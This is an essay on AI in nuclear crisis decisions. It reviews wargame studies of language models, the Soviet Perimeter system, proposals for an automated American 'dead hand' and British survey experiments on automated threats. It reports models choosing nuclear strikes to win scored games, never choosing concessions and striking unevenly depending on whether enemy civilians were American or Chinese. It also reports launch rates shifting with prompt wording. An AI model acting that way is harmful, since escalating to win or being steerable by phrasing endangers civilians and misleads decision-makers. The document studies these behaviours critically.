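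A game like this cannot show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing models with 214 national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the others. The models' aggression also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to state the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of the players' backgrounds.

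These experts provide a human baseline that most of the later experiments lack. But their game had no nuclear options, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed nuclear experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

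Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, running from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

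The program also simulated accidents. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew, but six of those games ended in an outright win well before the deadline.

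| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's games, and the wins leave out games against itself.

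Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a tactical strike and won.

The models never chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, including mere signalling, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

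Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its instructions said that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other. Four footnotes in the paper say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but the main text attributes both cases to accidents.

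The figures for tactical use may also somewhat overstate the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon. They count every action numbered 450 or higher, and two of the options above 450 are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figures also seem to include accidents, since GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only by accident, and an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. The share of deliberate use would still be high, and Payne concludes that the models treated all-out war, rather than the first nuclear explosion, as the line not to cross. This matters for battlefield weapons because an adviser that drew the line there might recommend using them.

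### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A lead of five points won the game. When Claude played itself, one side was losing by 3.95 points on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the enemy's cities while the other side threatened only military forces, and it won. The conditions for victory did not include keeping civilians alive, and the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn.

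The absence of concessions is less surprising under these rules, because a concession would usually have meant giving up territory, and territory decided who won. A person playing to win might also have refused. Payne calls the absence puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made models able to learn escalation but not surrender.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the model read that backing down would lead allies to defect. In the scenario about an imminent attack, it read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that launches after reading this may be following its instructions rather than showing a preference for nuclear war.

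Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, two of which involved threats to the state's survival. There is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered, since GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that did not enforce one. But the contrast rests on few games. The 17 percent is one case out of six, and two of those cases come from a single game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

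A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that the rules matter even more. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with an old border dispute. They let the players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. When they then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

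League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals of the game rather than from the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game had different goals from Payne's and also allowed free-form moves, so they cannot tell which difference prevented escalation. Goals also cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the same rules in Payne's games without deadlines.

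### One model, three answers

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2, so its behaviour can be compared across set-ups. The larger, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It varied the country and wording of 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

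Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the opposite extreme. The model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win but did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

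| Test of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no way to win or lose | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns, territory decides | Tactical level in 1 of 6 cases |
| Payne, deadline | Many turns, territory decides by a fixed date | Tactical level in 8 of 8 cases |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation, told to win | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

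Part of the difference comes from how the rates are counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model used a nuclear weapon on 2 percent of its turns, and turns were independent, it would do so at least once in about 28 percent of such games. To reach GPT-5.2's 64 percent, it would need to do so on about 6 percent of turns. A low rate per answer can therefore produce a high rate per crisis, so a model that a company reports almost never recommends something may still recommend it in a large share of crises.

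The rest of the difference must come from the set-up. An official who asked whether GPT-5.2 was likely to recommend nuclear use could get almost any answer, depending on the study consulted. This dependence on set-up weakens the alarming reading of Payne's results, but it offers little reassurance about using models as advisers, because real crises also have deadlines, leaders who expect to win and staff who write the instructions.

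In the benchmark, each of the eight models used nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that proposes nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

### Changing the prompt

Wording can make models more aggressive, and Elbaum and Panter tested whether it can also make them less so. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words telling it to consider de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Reducing the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

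Their result shows that users have a good deal of control over the model, though they tested only one model in one scenario. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some of the restraint might have been bad strategy. A staff that wants a firm response can also ask for one, and the president may see the resulting paper without the prompt. The staff's preference would then look like independent analysis.

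Changing the language used can unexpectedly alter how often a model launches. When Touchent asked the question in Japanese instead of English, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 93 to 17 percent of runs in the scenario where the two sides were level, and from 40 percent to zero where its side was already winning. In the winning scenario, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the model launched in 37 percent of runs. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral consequences of a launch, which the prompt had not raised. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language, so translating the prompt does not reliably prevent launches across models.

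The models' advice also varied with the country named. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because an adviser should take into account the countries' different nuclear policies.

That defence is harder to make for a result from *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test on a personal blog. A model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on its own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when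 playing China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. The test was small and the strike was not nuclear, but a government would want to know about such a tendency before asking a model about a crisis with China.

A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) studied this in written answers to military crises, and Jensen and colleagues confirmed it for nuclear questions. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

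If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, two staffs that each ask once will get conflicting advice 32 percent of the time. An official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once. Asking many times and reporting how often each answer came up would expose the inconsistency, but consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also used nuclear weapons most often.

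### What a simulation can show

Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." Payne argues that the experiment is useful because models can play thousands of games to explore how crises unfold, which would be impossible with real crises and very expensive with human players. But Payne adds that researchers must first calibrate the models against human behaviour to learn where the two match and where they diverge.

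The experiment did not include that calibration, since no people played the same games under the same rules. Payne compares the models with historical leaders and theories of strategy, but no leader has faced these rules. The high rate of nuclear use might therefore reflect the models, the game, or how anyone would act in a fictional war that is scored. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones in the study, as they now have.

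Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue, more fundamentally, that war games exist to study human judgement, and that a game between language models produces data only about language models. They are right that Payne's results are poor evidence of how a human president would behave. But the objection has less force for anyone considering a model as an adviser, who does need data about language models. The bigger problem for that purpose is that the models in these games were playing leaders. A model told to win as a head of state might write something quite different when asked to set out a leader's options, and none of these experiments compares the two roles.

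Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and private doubts rarely reach the training texts. This explanation is plausible, and Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar, but nobody has tested it by changing those texts. It also does not easily explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline.

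Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no war game run by language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that outsiders can check. Part of the concern is that models may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. They did both in Rivera and colleagues' game, while Payne's used fixed rules to settle the outcome. Matlin thinks the games are better used to stress-test models that might influence decisions. It seems right to judge Payne's study as a stress test too. It found that a model that looks restrained can change abruptly under a deadline, and a single well-documented failure of that kind is useful even if nobody can say how often it would happen.

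Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the form of the moves, could show where the escalation comes from. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the benchmark's questions, and want studies of people working with models. Those studies matter more for nuclear decisions. The effect of a model's advice on a decision will remain a guess until someone compares the choices experienced officials make in a simulated crisis with and without it.

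### Could models help leaders see where a crisis is heading?

Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help leaders understand how a conflict might escalate, while humans still make the decision. A staff under pressure may consider only two or three ways an enemy could respond. A model could produce fifty in a few minutes, including some that nobody had thought of, and planners could discard the foolish ones. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also says that AI should support human judgement rather than replace it. However, Rivera and colleagues list Scale AI among the firms developing military decision systems for the US government, so the company has an interest in the matter.

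The value of this help depends partly on how well models forecast. In Payne's games, Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action were within 50 points of the actual action 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. Fifty points is a wide margin in the middle of the ladder, where all-out conventional war is at 100 and nuclear signalling is at 125, so a forecast could count as accurate and still miss the start of nuclear threats. The models were also predicting other models rather than human leaders.

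The models' worst forecasting errors came when the stakes were highest. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would go no further than all-out conventional war, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 ordered a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote in its assessment that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but it still forecast only a threat. A person who saw only the forecast, and not the assessment behind it, would have missed that warning.

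This favours using models to widen the range of possibilities rather than to pick the most likely one. Panda and Reddie recommend something similar for war games, with models helping human players think through an adversary's possible responses. Staffs could do the same before a crisis, when they have time to question the results. But a model may just repeat history. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that treats every nuclear crisis as a repeat of Cuba in 1962 could produce many escalation paths without including the one the adversary is following.

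## Automated launch and the credibility of nuclear threats

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 so often did less than it had threatened that its opponent stopped expecting it to follow through. Human leaders face the same problem when they threaten a nuclear war that would also ruin their own country. One proposed remedy is to let a machine carry out the threat, so that nobody can back out.

### Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

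Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens a nuclear attack if the alliance intervenes. If NATO intervenes anyway, the Russian president must either accept this or start a war that could destroy Russia's cities. NATO's leaders can foresee this choice, so they have reason to think the threat is a bluff. Karnad criticizes India's threat of massive retaliation for the same reason and proposes smaller weapons as the remedy.

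The American strategist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1960s that a leader can gain by giving up control. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that a driver who swerves alone loses 10 points and the other gains 10, that neither gains or loses if both swerve, and that each loses 1,000 if they crash. If the other driver will go straight with probability *p*, swerving yields −10*p* on average, and going straight yields 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. Swerving is better when *p* is above 1 percent.

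In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window is almost certain not to swerve, so the other driver should. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel thrown out, believes there is no spare and still has time to turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they will crash.

Few leaders would give up control so completely. Schelling also described a milder version, the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains it with two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one who moves closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. A state can create a similar risk by putting its nuclear forces on high alert or by giving commanders advance authority to fire, known as pre-delegation. In both cases, barring an accident,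 a person must still choose to fire. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the same research, argues that automated launch could be more convincing because a computer follows its instructions however terrible the result.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. The main public descriptions come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket forces colonel who worked on it, and from Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Blair interviewed other people who had designed and operated the system. Together, these sources describe five steps.

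1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, sends a coded message that switches the system on. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. **Sensors.** Instruments monitor light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. **Contact with the leadership.** If the instruments register an explosion, the system tests its communications link to the General Staff. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, since someone is presumably alive to give orders.
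4. **Transfer of authority.** If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. **Launch.** Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order to fire. The missiles can then launch without their local crews.

The Soviets tested the last step on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

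### Was it fully automatic?

Soviet officials disagreed about whether the fourth step existed or the sensors could fire the command rockets by themselves. The best testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with Cold War planners. In a December 1992 interview, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that a system already in place would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader was dead, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He said the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

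Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently while chief of the General Staff, rejected the trigger and that it "was never realized". By his account, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told the Americans about the trigger.

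Other witnesses also disagree. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, said that Dead Hand was operational by the early 1980s but that someone had to activate it by hand. In 1993 Blair described equipment that composed and sent the launch order itself, with a small team present for "certain mechanical procedures", but he later called the system semi-automatic. Accounts also differ on the size of the bunker crew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button, while the historian David Hoffman describes three officers.

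The command rockets certainly existed, since the United States tracked one in flight. Most plausibly, the Soviets automated the sensors and the communications but left people between them. The interview records are summaries written from notes, so they cannot settle whether this is what the Soviets did.

Keeping people involved would have cost little. Perimeter was meant to act after nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership had gone silent, when a few more minutes would matter less than they do before an attack lands. Danilevich added that better warning and faster missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary. Korobushin said that an order took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site, so that Soviet missiles could leave before American warheads landed even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. (This sits awkwardly with Russian accounts of the Petrov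 incident, in which Soviet plans called for retaliating only after explosions.)

### A deterrent that nobody announced

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because the Americans learn of it too late. The Soviet government also kept its real system, Perimeter, secret. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimeter, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

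In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives two reasons for the secrecy: the Soviets feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died. Partial automation might therefore have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. This is the best argument for such a system, although there is no public evidence that a Soviet leader ever used it that way.

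Perimeter was therefore a poor example of Schelling's idea, because a secret machine can make retaliation more certain but cannot deter an opponent who does not know it exists.

The United States prepared for the same disaster by relying on people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These are almost the same conditions as Perimeter's. Britain's prime ministers leave sealed letters in missile submarines telling their captains what to do if the government no longer exists.

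### The case for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists want the United States to go further. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue as follows.

1. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and send the orders in time.
2. The time for this is shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, and sensors may miss a stealthy cruise missile altogether.
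3. The alternatives have serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, but this would mean accepting many American deaths and replacing missile silos with mobile launchers. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could also put its own missiles close to its rivals, hoping that shared danger would lead to arms control.
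4. The United States may therefore need an AI system that detects an attack, selects a response from options the president has already approved, and directs the forces.

Perimeter required nuclear explosions followed by a loss of contact with the Soviet leadership. Lowther and McGiffin's system would go well beyond this by acting on its own assessment of incoming weapons, possibly before any had landed and while the president was still alive.

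They acknowledge that AI's failures are "numerous" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for a decision, whichever solution the country chooses. They open *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) by asking whether the command system would let a president decide in time, and answer, "We do not know."

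The proposal alarmed critics. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed it up as giving AI control of the launch button. That is a little unfair, since the president would choose the permitted responses in advance, but nobody would check whether the attack was real. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* objects that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that led Petrov to doubt his computer.

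In the earlier worked example, a machine that launched whenever two independent sensors both raised an alarm would have nearly a 4 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within a century. If half of the sensors' false alarms coincided, the machine would start one about every five or six years.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument is weakest where it moves from short warning times to the need for automated launch. Submarine-launched missiles could already arrive in about 15 minutes during the Cold War, and the United States responded with its own submarines, airborne command posts and pre-delegated launch authority. Some of the new weapons also shorten warning less than their speed suggests. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly about as fast as the warheads of ordinary long-range missiles. They are harder to deal with mainly because they can change course and because they fly lower, where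 ground radars detect them later.

A state can prepare for the loss of its leaders by letting more people order a launch, as Prakash Menon proposes for India. It can protect its weapons by making them harder to find. Both measures are expensive, but neither requires a machine to decide within six minutes whether an attack is real.

### Guaranteeing retaliation and backing a demand

Perimeter and the American proposal are meant to deter a nuclear attack, but an aggressor could also use automation to protect something it had just seized. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish the two uses, which address different weaknesses in a threat.

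| | Guaranteeing retaliation | Backing an aggressor's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the threat | Nobody may be left to give the order | Nobody believes the leader would give it |
| Likely trigger | Nuclear explosions at home and loss of contact with leaders | A conventional move, such as aircraft taking off |
| Must the opponent know? | It helps, but retaliation works without it | Yes, or the threat has no effect |
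| Known case | Perimeter | None |

An enemy will readily believe that a state would retaliate after losing its cities, so automation only has to ensure that it can. An aggressor with surviving leaders and working weapons is able to launch, but its threat to start a nuclear war over a conventional setback is harder to believe. Automating that threat would also require a much more sensitive trigger. A retaliatory system can wait for nuclear explosions on its country's soil, which are rare and hard to mistake, while an aggressor's system would have to react to events such as military aircraft taking off, which happens every day.

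### Testing automated threats on the British

No state is known to have made an automated nuclear threat to win a concession, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied such threats through survey experiments in Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, and participants read up to three versions of his warning to NATO.

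- **Ambiguous:** Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and says that Russia could detect it. He does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** Putin says that Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does either of these things.
- **Automated:** Putin makes the same nuclear threat and adds that an AI system will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO attack.

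Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing the line, which measures the threat's effectiveness.

The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read the explicit version and half the automated one. Spelling out the nuclear threat raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35 to 56 percent and lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent.

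People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the ordinary explicit one (p < .001, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries). They were also less willing to cross the line (p < .05), and 20 percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Contrary to the predictions, automation did not significantly increase how threatening Russia seemed, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament.

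The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Because a real system might have an override, the study dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat significantly more credible. Its effect on willingness to cross the line was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

For the third study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Each MP read all three threats. The explicit and automated versions appeared in random order and used the second study's milder wording.

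| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous | Explicit | Automated | Added by automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
| Reluctance to cross it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18 points, significant at the 5% level |
| Chance of mistaken use if NATO does not cross it | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

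The MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line (p ≈ .02). Schwartz and Horowitz say all three studies provide some evidence for automated threats, but they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

They offer two untested explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. They may also have thought it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, an automated threat could work even on politicians who thought it no more likely to be carried out than one under human control.

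### How much weight the experiments can bear

The result for MPs is fragile. Nine percent of 117 people is only ten or eleven. The study also compared the explicit and automated threats on three outcomes. A strict correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about .017, and the p-value for this result was slightly higher, at .02.

How much automation contributes also depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, the automated threat increased reluctance by 0.56 points over the ambiguous one, but an ordinary explicit threat accounted for 0.39 of those points, so most of the increase came from making the threat explicit. By contrast, the share of people who supported crossing the line was 13.3 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the ambiguous one, and most of that reduction, about nine points, came from automation.

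The theory faces another difficulty because a threat gives its target a reason to yield only if yielding is safer than resisting. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line by 12.3 points, but it also raised the perceived chance of mistaken use if NATO stayed back by more than 13 points. The perceived danger grew by about as much either way, so automation did not increase the safety advantage of complying. Likewise, in the MPs' averages, crossing the line added about 12 points of risk under the explicit threat and about 11 under the automated one.

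Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then switches the system off. If Russia left it on to guard Estonia, the risk of an accident would remain, and NATO might decide that it had to destroy the system.

The experiments are still useful evidence that automation can affect how people, including legislators, react to a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest". But reading a scenario is very different from governing in a crisis, and many participants were willing to cross the line whichever threat they read.

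### Could an opponent verify the machine?

Participants in the experiments also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. In reality, an opponent would have great difficulty finding this out, which may be the biggest obstacle to making such a threat credible.

A state that automates nuclear launch would have difficulty proving to an enemy that it has given up control. It could demonstrate an automatic launch, but a test shows only what the equipment can do on that day, not that the system will be on during a crisis or that it has no override. The state could also publish its software, but an enemy might find a weakness in it, and the state could install a different version the next day.

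Perimeter's history is discouraging on this point. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test, but according to Blair it seemed unremarkable. Its significance became clear only after people who had worked on the system talked about it. Even with their testimony, nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether the system had an automatic trigger.

Lowther and McGiffin claim that Washington signalled it would not directly target Soviet leaders after learning of Perimeter, which would mean the system had influenced American policy. They give no evidence for this, and Woolsey's surprise suggests knowledge of Perimeter did not spread far.

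Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a state would have an incentive to bluff, but argue that even a modest chance that the machine is real could frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken above, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. But an ordinary nuclear threat already exceeds that, since the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent without automation. A machine that may not be real should therefore be judged by how much it adds. If the public had thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system was real and switched on, and had adjusted their estimates in proportion, the 12.3-point gain would have shrunk to about three points.

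Opponents may not react with caution to a reminder of an automated launch system. After the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in a social media post in 2025, Donald Trump responded by announcing on 1 August that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines, and he made no visible concession. This was hardly a test of the theory, because Medvedev was not using an automated system to back a specific demand.

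### Would its owner leave it on?

By nearly every account, the Soviet government kept Perimeter off except in a crisis. An aggressor would have to switch on its automated launch system while aircraft and missiles were moving on both sides and crews expected an attack. A stray NATO missile, or a radar fault that looked like one, could then start a nuclear war that the aggressor did not want.

The sensible precaution for an automated launch system is a human override, but an override gives the decision back to the leader and so restores the original doubt about whether the threat is real. Removing the override strengthens the commitment but creates an enormous risk. The most attractive choice for the leader is to announce that the system is on while leaving it off. The opponent knows this too, and so has reason to doubt the announcement.

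Some leaders might still take the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz point to a government that is losing a war and willing to gamble, and to autocrats who distrust their officers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few loyal people could control them. Such a government would be more believable if it claimed to have given a machine launch authority. Russia is the obvious candidate in the experiments because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not publicly committed to human control.

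The target of a nuclear threat could also commit itself first. NATO governments could declare that no nuclear threat would keep them from defending Estonia, and could place enough troops there that an invasion would involve them from the first hour. An aggressor would then have to activate its automated launch system knowing that NATO had already committed itself to fight.

### What AI adds to 1980s electronics

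AI adds very little to a system like Perimeter. Instruments in the 1980s could already detect a nuclear explosion and test a communications link, and a few fixed rules could combine the results. A learned model would make the system harder for its owner to check without making retaliation much more certain.

Learned models would matter more for a machine that backed a demand. Perimeter's sensors could not have distinguished NATO aircraft attacking Russian troops from NATO aircraft on a training flight. A modern system might do so by combining radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages, which would let a state respond automatically to many more kinds of behaviour. But a more complicated trigger is harder for an opponent to predict. If even Russian engineers could not state exactly what would trigger the system, NATO could not reliably avoid triggering it.

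AI could also make a bluff more plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz note that, after recent progress in AI, a claim to have automated nuclear launch could easily seem technically credible. This helps an aggressor persuade others that it could build such a system, but doesn't show that the aggressor has switched one on.

A language model would be a particularly poor choice for this job. Schelling's argument requires a machine that will carry out the threat without reconsidering. In Touchent's tests, just translating the prompt could change how often Claude launched, so an opponent might hope to find words that would change the model's answer. An opponent would have no such hope against a simple circuit that fires when a sensor trips, which makes the circuit both more credible and more dangerous.

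AI's larger effect on automated launch may therefore be indirect. Horowitz and colleagues expect that states that fear losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to find, or if governments merely believed that it would, more states might want a system like Perimeter, which they could build with old electronics.

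## Whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has the strongest reason to automate retaliation, and some strategists think AI will make that fear realistic.

1. Satellites, radars, underwater microphones and radio receivers collect more data than analysts can examine. AI can combine these data and pick out the traces of a missile launcher or a submarine.
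2. Weapons that survive by hiding therefore become trackable.
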